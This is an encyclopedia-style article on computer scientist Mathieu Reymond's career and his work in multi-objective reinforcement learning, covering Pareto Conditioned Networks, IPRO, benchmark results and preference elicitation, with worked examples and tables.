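# Mathieu Reymond: career and research in multi-objective reinforcement learning

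## Career, collaborators and the problem of conflicting objectives

Mathieu Reymond is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward. Most of his publications up to 2024 concern multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which each action earns a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective the user cares about. Improving one objective often worsens another. Reymond received his doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in 2023 and then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal.

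### Education and posts

Reymond earned all his degrees at VUB, which dates his BSc in computer science to 2015 and his MSc, with a specialisation in artificial intelligence, to 2017. He stayed on in the university's Artificial Intelligence Lab as a doctoral student and teaching assistant, where Ann Nowé supervised him and Diederik Roijers co-supervised. By his defence, he had supervised two master's theses and one bachelor's thesis, and had published nine peer-reviewed articles in conferences and journals and five more in workshops, according to VUB (2023).

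Reymond defended his thesis on 30 August 2023. The faculty's notice of the degree, VUB's *PhD Mathieu Reymond* (2023), gives its title as *On incorporating prior knowledge about the decision maker in multi-objective reinforcement learning*. The "decision maker" is the person or body whose preferences determine which trade-off is best, such as a government, a dam operator or a patient. Three members of the jury came from VUB: Geraint Wiggins, who chaired it, Elisa Gonzalez Boix, its secretary, and Sam Verboven. The two outside members, Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden, had both written with Reymond the year before.

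Reymond worked in Sarath Chandar's group at Mila from March 2024 to February 2026, according to the Chandar Lab's *Publications d'Mathieu Reymond*. On his own page, he describes his research there as reinforcement learning for scientific discovery through efficient exploration. Papers from the group are still coming out, including one on exploration that Mila lists for the NeurIPS conference in December 2026.

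Reymond's most recent known affiliation is with Insilico Medicine. Gordon (2026), in *AI drug startup Insilico Medicine launches an AI ‘gym’ to help models*, describes it as a US-based, Hong Kong-listed AI drug discovery company. *MMAI Gym for Science* (Kuznetsov, Miftahutdinov and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper dated 3 March 2026, lists the affiliation but gives no job title or starting date. The paper describes a small language model that the team trained, partly by RL, on drug discovery tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules.

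### Collaborators

Roijers, the co-supervisor, co-wrote most of the doctoral papers, including those on learning a user's preferences by asking questions, on preferences that a weighted sum cannot express, and on cooperation between several agents. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022), which he did not co-write, presents the algorithm at the centre of the doctoral work. It trains a single neural network to produce many different trade-offs on request. Eugenio Bargiacchi, then also at VUB, worked with Reymond on two of the studies on learning preferences as well.

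Conor Hayes, of the National University of Ireland Galway, shared Reymond's interest in preferences that a weighted sum cannot express. Together they developed an actor-critic method for such preferences, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of how well it performs, and a tree search method for decisions under risk. They also co-wrote a study of COVID-19 policy. Its last author was Pieter Libin, who held posts at VUB, Hasselt University and KU Leuven. Libin had earlier worked with Reymond on one of the papers on asking people about their preferences.

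*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) is a long introduction to the field for researchers who know ordinary RL and want to handle several objectives. Reymond is one of its eighteen authors, along with Nowé, Roijers, Bargiacchi and the two outside members of his later jury. The definitions that follow come mostly from the guide.

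### Rewards with more than one number

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Because the return is one number, any two policies can be ranked by their expected return, though they may tie.

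The operator of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant wants to generate electricity, but also to avoid floods downstream and keep enough water for irrigation. A MORL agent receives a separate number for each of these objectives, so its reward is a vector. Its return is also a vector, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the reward vectors at successive steps, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the rewards are added separately for each objective. The value of a policy is its expected return.

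Vectors cannot always be ranked from best to worst. One outcome *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so (6, 3) dominates (5, 3). But neither (6, 3) nor (3, 6) dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates; from any point on it, improving one objective means worsening another. The true front is seldom known, so an algorithm estimates it with a *coverage set*, the non-dominated outcomes it has found so far.

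Choosing a point on the front requires knowing what the decision maker wants. A *utility function* represents these preferences by turning a vector of returns into one number. The minimal assumption is that the function is monotonic, meaning that more of any objective, with no loss elsewhere, never makes the decision maker worse off. A much stronger assumption is *linear scalarisation*, where the function is a weighted sum of the objectives, with positive weights that add up to 1. When Reymond and colleagues surveyed recent MORL research in 2022, most of it assumed a linear utility function.

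Linear scalarisation is convenient, but it can miss outcomes that people want. Suppose a system with two objectives can reach exactly three outcomes, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, the outcomes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme outcomes always scores at least 5, and (4, 4) never scores highest.

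| Outcome | Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | Worse-served objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Yet someone who judges an outcome by its worse-served objective, as in the last column, prefers (4, 4). A person sharing a budget between two hospitals might judge this way. No choice of weights will produce the policy they want, because (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes. Mathematicians call this a concave region of the front, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects points there.

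In the example, (4, 4) may not be worth having if the system can make random choices. If it tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to aim for (10, 0) or (0, 10), its average outcome is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Hayes and colleagues point out that, once random choices are allowed, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to build a whole Pareto front.

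The coin toss's value depends on whether the average or each single outcome matters to the decision maker. If only the long-run average matters, the decision maker averages the outcomes first and then applies the utility function, and the coin toss scores 5. This is the *scalarised expected returns* criterion. If each episode matters by itself, the decision maker applies the utility function first and then averages, and the coin toss scores 0 because one objective gets nothing every time. This is the *expected scalarised returns* criterion, and the guide's example is a patient who has to live with the result of one course of treatment. The two criteria always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, which is one reason people who use only weighted sums can overlook the difference.

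Reymond and colleagues exclude random policies in the paper on Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), because a dam operator does not want a policy with some chance of draining the reservoir, even if it looks optimal on average. Under that restriction, points like (4, 4) are worth finding.

### The case against one hand-made reward

Most RL researchers and engineers combine several objectives into one reward before training starts. For the reservoir, an engineer might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for each unit of power and a smaller penalty for each day farmers go short of water. The engineer trains the agent, looks at what it does, then changes the numbers and retrains it until its behaviour seems acceptable.

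Reymond and colleagues argue in introducing PCN that combining objectives into one weighted reward is prone to error and takes expert knowledge and a lot of tuning. An engineer who wants twice the power output cannot simply double the reward for power, because the resulting behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues add that papers tend to report only the last trial run, which hides most of the work. They conclude that a multi-objective method may take less work overall. That is plausible but hard to check without reports of the earlier runs, and multi-objective methods can also take a lot of work, because the number of optimal policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

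A deeper complaint is that the engineer, rather than the decision maker, ends up choosing the trade-off. An engineer who tunes a single reward stops at the first acceptable policy, so the decision maker never sees the others, though one may have been much better for a small sacrifice. Choosing the numbers in the reward also means judging how much flooding a megawatt is worth. According to the guide, that judgement belongs to the government or whoever else answers for the reservoir. If an agent learns the Pareto front, they can make it themselves by looking at the available outcomes, picking one and running the corresponding policy. If they change their minds later, they can pick another without retraining the agent.

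Separate objectives also make an agent's choices easier to examine afterwards. The guide gives the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase. With a single reward, its designers can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, they can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. They can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave it the wrong weight, which are faults that need different fixes.

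Non-linear preferences raise a difficulty beyond the choice of weights. Standard RL algorithms rely on rewards that add up over time. A weighted sum is compatible with this, because weighting each step's reward and then adding gives the same total as adding first and then weighting. This doesn't hold for the hospital-budget preference, which depends on the minimum across objectives. In a two-step episode with rewards (4, 0) and (0, 4), the return is (4, 4), so the minimum is 4. Taking the minimum at each step and then adding gives 0. An engineer who puts the minimum into the step-by-step reward therefore trains the agent for a different goal.

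The guide's introduction gives practical evidence from one direct comparison, on the control of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. An early study used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions and found better policies than the first had reported. This is one case, but it is the kind of loss the argument predicts, because nobody had reason to think the first result was poor until someone looked at the alternatives.

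### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), who include some of the best-known researchers in RL, hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the spot. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and in doing so discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. Earlier researchers had treated such skills as separate problems. They discuss conflicting goals only briefly, stating that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that it can also come from a human who judges the behaviour.

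Several of Reymond's collaborators, including Hayes, Roijers and Libin, disagreed in a twelve-author reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that a single reward may account for some abilities, such as imitation, but objects to reducing several objectives to a weighted combination, for the reason the three outcomes illustrate. It also mentions lexicographic preferences, in which the first objective has absolute priority and the second only breaks ties; no single number can represent these in general. It argues that a single reward is the special case, being a vector of length one, in response to the charge that multi-objective methods only solve special cases. An agent that has only seen a combined reward has little information to help it adapt when its user's priorities change, whereas one that has tracked each objective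 can adapt almost immediately.

The argument from concave fronts is decisive against weighted sums, but it doesn't settle the case against Silver and colleagues, because a single reward need not be a weighted sum. If the designer of the three-outcome system knows that the user cares about the worse-served objective, the designer can give the agent nothing until the end of the episode and then a single reward equal to the smaller of the two totals. An ordinary RL agent that keeps track of its running totals could in principle learn to reach (4, 4) from this reward, though learning may be slow because the reward comes late and gives little information about which actions earned it.

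The trick works only if the designer knows the utility function before training and the user sticks to it. These conditions often don't hold with real decision makers, and the reply is strongest in those cases. Silver and colleagues were mainly asking where intelligent abilities come from. Their hypothesis could be true without making it any easier for a water authority to choose between generating power and preventing floods.

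Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that building a general artificial intelligence around a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Reymond did not co-write the reply. His own page has no statement on AI safety or governance, and general web and news searches for his name found none.

### The plan of the thesis

A designer who knows nothing about the user can safely target the Pareto front, since it contains a best outcome for any monotonic preference. But the front can be very large, and much of the effort of finding it goes into outcomes the user would never consider. Reymond's thesis is about using what is known about the user to avoid that effort. Its abstract, published by VUB, distinguishes three situations. When the utility function is known, the agent can optimise it directly while still tracking the objectives separately. When it is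 partly known, the agent can question the decision maker during learning, but has to work out when a question is worth asking. When it is unknown, a single model learns to produce any of the trade-offs, and the decision maker chooses at the end. Reymond tried this last approach on epidemic control, with hospital admissions and lost social contacts as the competing objectives.

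## Pareto Conditioned Networks and the question of guarantees

Training a separate policy for each point on the Pareto front wastes experience, because what the agent learns while aiming for one point doesn't help it reach the next. In May 2022, Reymond and colleagues presented PCN at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. PCN avoids this waste by training a single network that takes the desired outcome as an input, so it can learn all the trade-offs from the same experience.

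### Learning from what happened

Most RL algorithms keep revising their estimate of the best action, so the network's training target keeps changing. PCN avoids this by training the network to predict which action the agent took in past episodes when it went on to achieve a given return. Every past episode, good or bad, is a correct example for the return it achieved. The idea comes from earlier single-objective work on reward-conditioned policies, or upside-down reinforcement learning.

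The network takes as input the current state, the desired horizon (how many steps should remain) and the desired return (the reward vector to collect in those steps). It outputs a score for each action, expressing confidence that the action will lead to that return in that many steps. Learning becomes an ordinary classification problem, with actions as the labels.

The agent collects its own training data, acting at random for the first few episodes. Suppose it steers a submarine, each move costs one unit of fuel, and the third move reaches a treasure worth 5. The rewards are (0, −1), (0, −1) and (5, −1). Ignoring discounting, PCN turns the episode into three labelled points:

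| State | Steps left | Return from here on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| before move 1 | 3 | (5, −3) | move 1 |
| before move 2 | 2 | (5, −2) | move 2 |
| before move 3 | 1 | (5, −1) | move 3 |

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ yₐ log π(a | s, h, R), where π is the probability the network gives to action a, and yₐ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action taken. It is 1.39 when that probability is 0.25 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

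At run time, a user who wants that treasure asks for (5, −3) in three steps. After the first reward, PCN subtracts what the agent has received, (0, −1), which leaves (5, −2) with two steps to go. The second reward leaves (5, −1) with one step to go, and the last leaves nothing to collect. The requests at each step match the inputs in the table, so the network always receives the kind of request it trained on.

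A network that imitates random episodes won't do much better than they did, so during training PCN sets targets slightly higher than the returns it has seen. It picks a non-dominated return from its dataset at random and raises one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns. If those returns are (1, −1), (5, −3) and (8, −6), the standard deviation for treasure is about 2.9. Starting from (5, −3), PCN might set a target anywhere up to (7.9, −3). That target may be impossible, but PCN can still learn from the episode because it labels it with the return it achieved. During training the agent samples actions in proportion to their scores, for variety, and afterwards it always takes the highest-scoring action.

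The dataset holds a fixed number of episodes, and PCN has to choose which to drop. It scores each episode by the negative of its distance to the nearest non-dominated return, so episodes on the coverage set score 0. Early in training there are few of these, and an agent that kept only them would go on repeating them. PCN therefore also computes a crowding distance, which sums, over the objectives, the gap between a return's neighbours on either side. If this distance is 0.2 or less, PCN subtracts a small constant c from the score and doubles the result. An isolated return one unit from the coverage set scores −1, while a crowded one scores −2(1 + c). Without c, duplicates on the coverage set would still score 0.

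### Benchmark results

Comparing two algorithms means comparing two sets of outcomes, and each set may be better in some regions. The usual measure is the *hypervolume*, the volume of all outcomes that the coverage set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For example, if the true front is (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) and an algorithm finds only the two ends, its hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 7, compared with 11 for the full front. The *ε-indicator* is the largest shortfall anywhere on the front. In this example, the nearest substitute for the missing point (3, 3) falls short by 2 on its worst objective, so ε is 2.

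Reymond and colleagues discuss weaknesses in both measures. A gain in hypervolume doesn't correspond to any particular gain for the user, and with many objectives a single point can change the hypervolume drastically. The ε-indicator is easier to interpret, but it requires knowing the true front, and one missed point gives an otherwise perfect set a bad score. They therefore add a version that averages the shortfalls, which gives 0.67 in the example.

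They compared PCN with two algorithms that also do not assume a weighted sum. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a probability distribution from which it can draw any number of policies, but nobody knows what a policy will achieve before running it. The Radial Algorithm trains a fixed number of policies separately, each with a different weighting of the objectives' gradients. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

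| Environment | Measure | PCN | MONES | Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | hypervolume | 22,845 ± 19 | 17,385 ± 6,521 | 22,437 ± 49 |
| | ε | 0.039 ± 0.087 | 0.687 ± 0.222 | 0.667 ± 0.000 |
| Minecart | hypervolume | 197.6 ± 0.7 | 123.8 ± 23.0 | 123.9 ± 0.3 |
| | ε | 0.271 ± 0.087 | 1.596 ± 0.889 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Crossroad | hypervolume | 539.5 ± 6.3 | 429.1 ± 27.5 | 466.0 ± 31.2 |
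| | ε | 0.247 ± 0.172 | 0.660 ± 0.200 | 0.408 ± 0.039 |

Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem, has ten points on a concave front. PCN was the only algorithm to recover all ten in its best run, but its mean ε of 0.039 shows that not every run did so. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean. With five runs and no negative errors, that can hardly happen unless four runs were almost perfect and the fifth missed by about 0.2. The Radial Algorithm found only the ends of the front and still reached 98% of PCN's hypervolume, which is a good reason not to rely on hypervolume alone.

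In Minecart, the agent steers a cart to collect two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. PCN found a wide range of ore mixtures, while the other two algorithms found a few and used more fuel on them. In Crossroad, the agent controls traffic lights based on an image-like state and balances the number of cars that get through against their waiting time. PCN's outcomes dominated the others nearly everywhere, except for the policy of never changing the lights, which all three algorithms found.

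To test larger numbers of objectives, Reymond and colleagues built Walkroom, an artificial grid with one dimension per objective, and ran each algorithm 20 times at each size from two to nine objectives. MONES matched or beat PCN on the ε-indicator up to four objectives, probably because PCN missed a few points. PCN was generally ahead on hypervolume and average shortfall, and above four objectives MONES fell well behind. The Radial Algorithm required too much computation to run beyond five objectives, so from six upwards PCN was compared only with MONES.

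### Luck mistaken for skill

Labelling an action with the outcome that followed credits the action for that outcome, which in a random environment may have been luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions that appear equally often in the training data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. Of the episodes that ended with exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled and won. A network trained to imitate these episodes will gamble a third of the time when asked for a return of 1, and its average return will be ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the losing gambles are all labelled with other returns.

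Paster and colleagues proved that a policy trained this way reliably reaches a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no extra information about how the chance events turned out. They tested Decision Transformer, a well-known single-objective method of this kind, on tasks where the best possible average is 1. It scored −0.02 on the gamble, 0.8 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. Their method groups episodes so that the groups carry no information about luck, then trains on each group's average return. It scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81 on the same tasks.

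Unlike Decision Transformer, PCN takes the highest-scoring action at run time, so in the example it would choose the safe one. But suppose the gamble won 5 half the time and lost 10 otherwise, which gives the same average. Every episode with a return of 5 would then involve gambling, so a request for 5 would make PCN gamble. PCN's pruning should make this worse, because 5 dominates 1 and the lucky episodes become the coverage set. Similarly, a year in which a reservoir was kept full through a storm season that happened to stay dry would look better than any prudent year. The Pareto front consists of expected returns, while PCN's dataset holds the returns of single episodes, and in a random environment the two can differ a lot.

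Repeated training does not necessarily fix the problem either. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) study an algorithm that, much like PCN, takes a horizon and a goal as input. In their counterexample, the agent has one move and two equally common goals. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6, for example, and the other goal otherwise. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that starts at random learns to take the matching action only 60% of the time, because that action accounts for 60% of the episodes that reached the goal. It therefore succeeds 52% of the time, and retraining on the new episodes changes nothing. An agent that starts out optimal also falls to 52%. Taking the likelier action, as PCN does after training, would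 fix this case but not the gamble that pays 5.

The theoretical results are better for environments with little randomness. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that algorithms of this family converge to optimal policies in deterministic environments. Under some further conditions, they also stay near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. The proofs assume a finite environment, unlimited data and no approximation by a neural network, so they don't carry over to PCN as used in practice.

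Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that when success is a yes-or-no event, exactly imitating successful episodes never lowers the chance of success but may hardly raise it. With two slot machines that win 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, an agent that starts by choosing at random improves from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo also warns against defining success as a return above some threshold, since the threshold may not be what the user wants. The gamble that pays 5 illustrates this problem, because imitating the winners produces more wins of 5 but loses money.

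PCN can cope with some randomness. It did well in Minecart, which is a random environment, and the 2022 paper's definition of the problem allows for random transitions. But in *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) describe PCN as designed for deterministic environments.

### A method with a proof

Even in a deterministic environment, PCN is not guaranteed to find the whole front. Its exploration depends on the network responding sensibly to requests it has never seen, and when it stops improving, the user can't tell whether the front is complete. Röpke and colleagues address this with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which splits the search into a series of single-objective problems.

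IPRO begins by maximising each objective alone. This gives the ends of the front and a box that must contain the rest. It then picks a point in the box, called a referent, and uses a solver, the *Pareto oracle*, to look for a policy that beats the referent on every objective. If the oracle succeeds, IPRO can discard every outcome that the new one dominates. It can also discard every outcome that beats the new one on all objectives, since such outcomes must be impossible. If the oracle fails, IPRO rules out everything that beats the referent.

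The three outcomes from the discussion of weighted sums, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), illustrate the procedure. The two extreme outcomes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), define a box from (0, 0) to (10, 10), and an undiscovered outcome could still be up to 10 better on some objective than anything found. IPRO takes (0, 0) as its referent, and the oracle returns (4, 4), the point that no weighted sum can find. This leaves two rectangles, with lower corners at (0, 4) and (4, 0), and reduces the largest possible error from 10 to 4. The oracle finds no further outcome from either corner, so the front is complete.

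In the experiments, the oracle looks for the policy with the largest worst-case margin over the referent. It rescales the margins for all objectives, takes the smallest, and adds a small multiple of their sum to break ties. With (0, 0) as the referent, the smallest margin is 4 for (4, 4) and 0 for the point at either end.

Röpke and colleagues prove that the error bound never rises. For any tolerance above zero, IPRO finishes in a finite number of steps with a set that comes within the tolerance of every point on the front. They also prove that IPRO needs at most k₁k₂…k_d − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)…(k_d − 1) steps for d objectives, where kⱼ is the range of objective j divided by the tolerance, rounded up. If every kⱼ is 10, the limit is 19 steps for two objectives, 3,439 for four and over 600 million for nine. These are worst-case figures, but each step can require training a policy.

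With zero tolerance, IPRO converges to the exact front in the limit under three extra assumptions: the front consists of finitely many continuous pieces that include their endpoints, the choice of referents keeps returning to the regions with the largest possible error, and the oracle can return any point on the front.

In practice, the most important assumption is that the oracle is right. Solvers with strong guarantees exist for policies that may randomise. But Röpke and colleagues want deterministic policies with memory for safety reasons, and for these the oracle's problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. As the oracle, they use modified versions of three standard RL algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), which can miss a solution that exists. IPRO can correct its records if a later result exposes such a mistake, but otherwise the error remains.

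Reymond welcomed the paper's acceptance on Bluesky on 18 February 2025, writing that the algorithm ends up at the Pareto front and offers "strong guarantees" on how far off it can be. That is true of IPRO with a sound oracle. The guarantee doesn't extend to the versions used in the experiments, so they can be judged only by their experimental results.

The next table gives the error of the final fronts over five runs, where lower is better. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling everything the algorithms found. GPI-LS and Envelope Q-Learning assume a weighted sum.

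| Algorithm | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 1.22 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.54 ± 0.11 | 2.84 ± 0.39 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.11 ± 0.01 | 15.02 ± 1.42 |
| PCN | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.67 ± 0.20 | 18.95 ± 1.76 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 ± 2.7 | 0.42 ± 0.00 | 8.50 ± 0.12 |
| Envelope Q-Learning | 28.6 ± 46.8 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 11.41 ± 0.62 |

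PCN's result of zero on Deep Sea Treasure isn't comparable with the 0.039 from 2022, because in this comparison every algorithm kept all the good outcomes it found during training. PCN also reached zero with fewer samples than IPRO, which learns one policy at a time. On Minecart, PCN and IPRO with PPO perform equally well, and the weighted-sum methods do best, on a Pareto front designed to suit them.

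PCN's worst result is on MO-Reacher, where the agent tries to stay close to four balls at once. The environment is deterministic, so luck can't explain the result. PCN missed part of the front, and in normal use its user wouldn't have known, because there would be no pooled front to compare against. IPRO's advantage also depends heavily on the oracle, since with DQN it did little better than PCN.

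### Extensions of PCN

Reymond continued to work on PCN, presenting a variant called Wasserstein-autoencoded Pareto Conditioned Networks (WAE-PCN) with Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez at a workshop in May 2023. Other groups have applied PCN to water management, cyber defence and battery control, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026).

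Michailidis and colleagues adapt PCN to problems where each objective is the benefit to a different social group. Many outcomes on the Pareto front of such a problem are very unequal, and a planner who cares about fairness doesn't need them. Their Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN) keeps PCN's network and training but changes which episodes it retains. It sorts each return from the worst-off group to the best-off and takes running totals, so (8, 0) becomes (0, 8) and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). The second return now dominates the first, although neither dominated the other before. A parameter λ lets the planner loosen the criterion. Even without loosening, the filter can keep very unequal outcomes such as (8, 0), which survives next to (3, 4) because its total is higher.

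They tested both networks on planning a transport line in Xi'an, dividing the city into two to ten groups by house prices. PCN did well with few groups, but LCN achieved a higher hypervolume with more than four groups, and PCN's hypervolume collapsed with more than seven. PCN offered fewer than ten policies with three groups and more than sixty with ten. All the algorithms had only 30,000 training steps, so PCN might have recovered with more. Still, this is a harder test than Walkroom, and it weakens the 2022 claim that PCN scales well with the number of objectives.

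Michailidis and colleagues also dispute PCN's stability. Reymond and colleagues had argued that supervised learning removes the problem of a moving training target, but PCN keeps replacing its episodes as it finds better ones, so the training data keeps changing. One remedy in the LCN paper is to judge every episode by its distance from a single reference point, such as the highest total found so far, divided equally among the groups. With more than five groups, this raised the policies' average utility for planners with randomly drawn weights. However, it assumes something about what the planner wants, which PCN was designed to avoid.

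## Preferences that are known, asked for or unknown

PCN has to search the whole Pareto front because it assumes almost nothing about the decision maker's preferences. Reymond's thesis also covers two other situations, one where the agent has the decision maker's utility function from the start and one where it can ask the decision maker questions while it learns.

### A known utility function

When the utility function is known, an agent needs to learn only one policy. Reymond, Hayes, Steckelmacher, Roijers and Nowé developed an algorithm for this case in *Actor-critic multi-objective reinforcement learning for non-linear utility functions* (2023). Reymond dates the first version to July 2021. The algorithm maximises the average utility of the returns, E[u(R)], which can differ from the utility of the average return, u(E[R]), when the utility function isn't a weighted sum.

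In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) point out that when average utility is the goal, the best action depends on what the agent has already earned. For example, before the 2008 crash, many investment bankers had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their returns. After a loss, only increasingly risky bets could still earn them a bonus.

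The same thing happens when utility is the smaller of two objectives. Suppose an agent has one decision left and can either take (4, 4) for certain or flip a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10):

| Earned so far | Last decision | Possible totals | Average utility | Utility of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | take (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | flip the coin | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0 | 5 |
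| (10, 0) | take (4, 4) | (14, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | flip the coin | (20, 0) or (10, 10) | 5 | 5 |

An agent that wants the highest average utility should take the certain reward if it has earned nothing, and flip the coin if it already has (10, 0). Choosing by the average result of each option would make it flip the coin both times. It also has to consider its earnings, since the options are the same in both cases.

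In an actor-critic method, the critic predicts the future return, but an ordinary critic predicts only its average. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024), which reuses the critic from Reymond's study, explains that applying a utility function to that average would optimise the wrong criterion. Reymond's critic instead learns a probability for each possible future return, using a grid of values. The agent can then add the rewards already earned, R⁻, to each possible future return z and compute the average utility as Σ p(z | s) u(R⁻ + z), where p(z | s) is the critic's probability of z from state s.

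The grid requires the most computation. With 11 values per objective, it has 121 cells for two objectives and 161,051 for five, so the method suits problems with few objectives.

The natural baseline is Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), which Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018) designed for the same criterion in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*. EUPG has no critic. It plays an episode to the end, applies the utility function to the total return and uses the result to adjust the probability of every action taken. Its loss is −Σ u(R⁻ₜ + R⁺ₜ) log π(aₜ | sₜ, R⁻ₜ, t), where R⁺ₜ is the return from step t onwards. Because each episode gives only one sample of the return, a sensible action followed by bad luck looks like a poor one until the agent has seen many more episodes. A critic that has learned the whole distribution of returns should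 reduce this noise.

The VUB thesis abstract describes the new algorithm as more stable and efficient than single-objective solvers. It doesn't mention EUPG, which is a harder comparison because, like the new algorithm, it adds up past and future rewards before applying the utility function. *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, in which Peng, Pauwels and Baier propose their own method, criticises both EUPG and Reymond's algorithm, which they call MOCAC.

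Hayes and Reymond also used planning for this problem. Their tree search simulates many ways an episode could continue, adds the rewards the agent has already received to each simulated return, and averages the utilities of the totals. Hayes and colleagues report that two versions of it achieved higher average utility than existing multi-objective methods, though planning requires a model that can be simulated. More recent methods have formal guarantees. For instance, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues prove that the return distributions their algorithm learns converge, provided that small changes in the return never cause disproportionately large changes in utility.

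### Asking the decision maker

Few people could write down their utility function, and asking them to score outcomes is unreliable because the scores can shift with mood or the weather. Reymond's two studies on questioning users instead use comparisons, which tend to be more consistent. The user sees two reward vectors, such as (6, 3) and (3, 6), and picks the better one.

Both studies use a *multi-objective multi-armed bandit*, a simplified problem with no states. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each choice yields a random reward vector. The agent has to learn each arm's average reward and the user's preferences at the same time.

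The earlier study, which Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) titled *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, concerns cases where results count during learning, as when a city tries out ways of deploying ambulances that are already in service. It measures *regret*, the total utility lost by pulling arms other than the best one. Its algorithm, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), models the user's preferences with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to smooth functions without assuming a particular formula. After each answer from the user, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards functions that fit the answer, with some allowance for the user's mistakes. A Gaussian process cannot guarantee that more of an objective is always better, so GUTS enforces this separately by discarding dominated arms.

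To decide when to ask about preferences, GUTS draws two plausible utility functions from its current belief, along with one plausible set of average rewards. If the best arm differs between the two functions, an answer could change what the agent does, so GUTS considers asking about those two arms. It asks only if the rewards seen so far differ significantly between them (at the 1% level). As the belief narrows, the two functions lead to different arms less often, and GUTS asks fewer questions.

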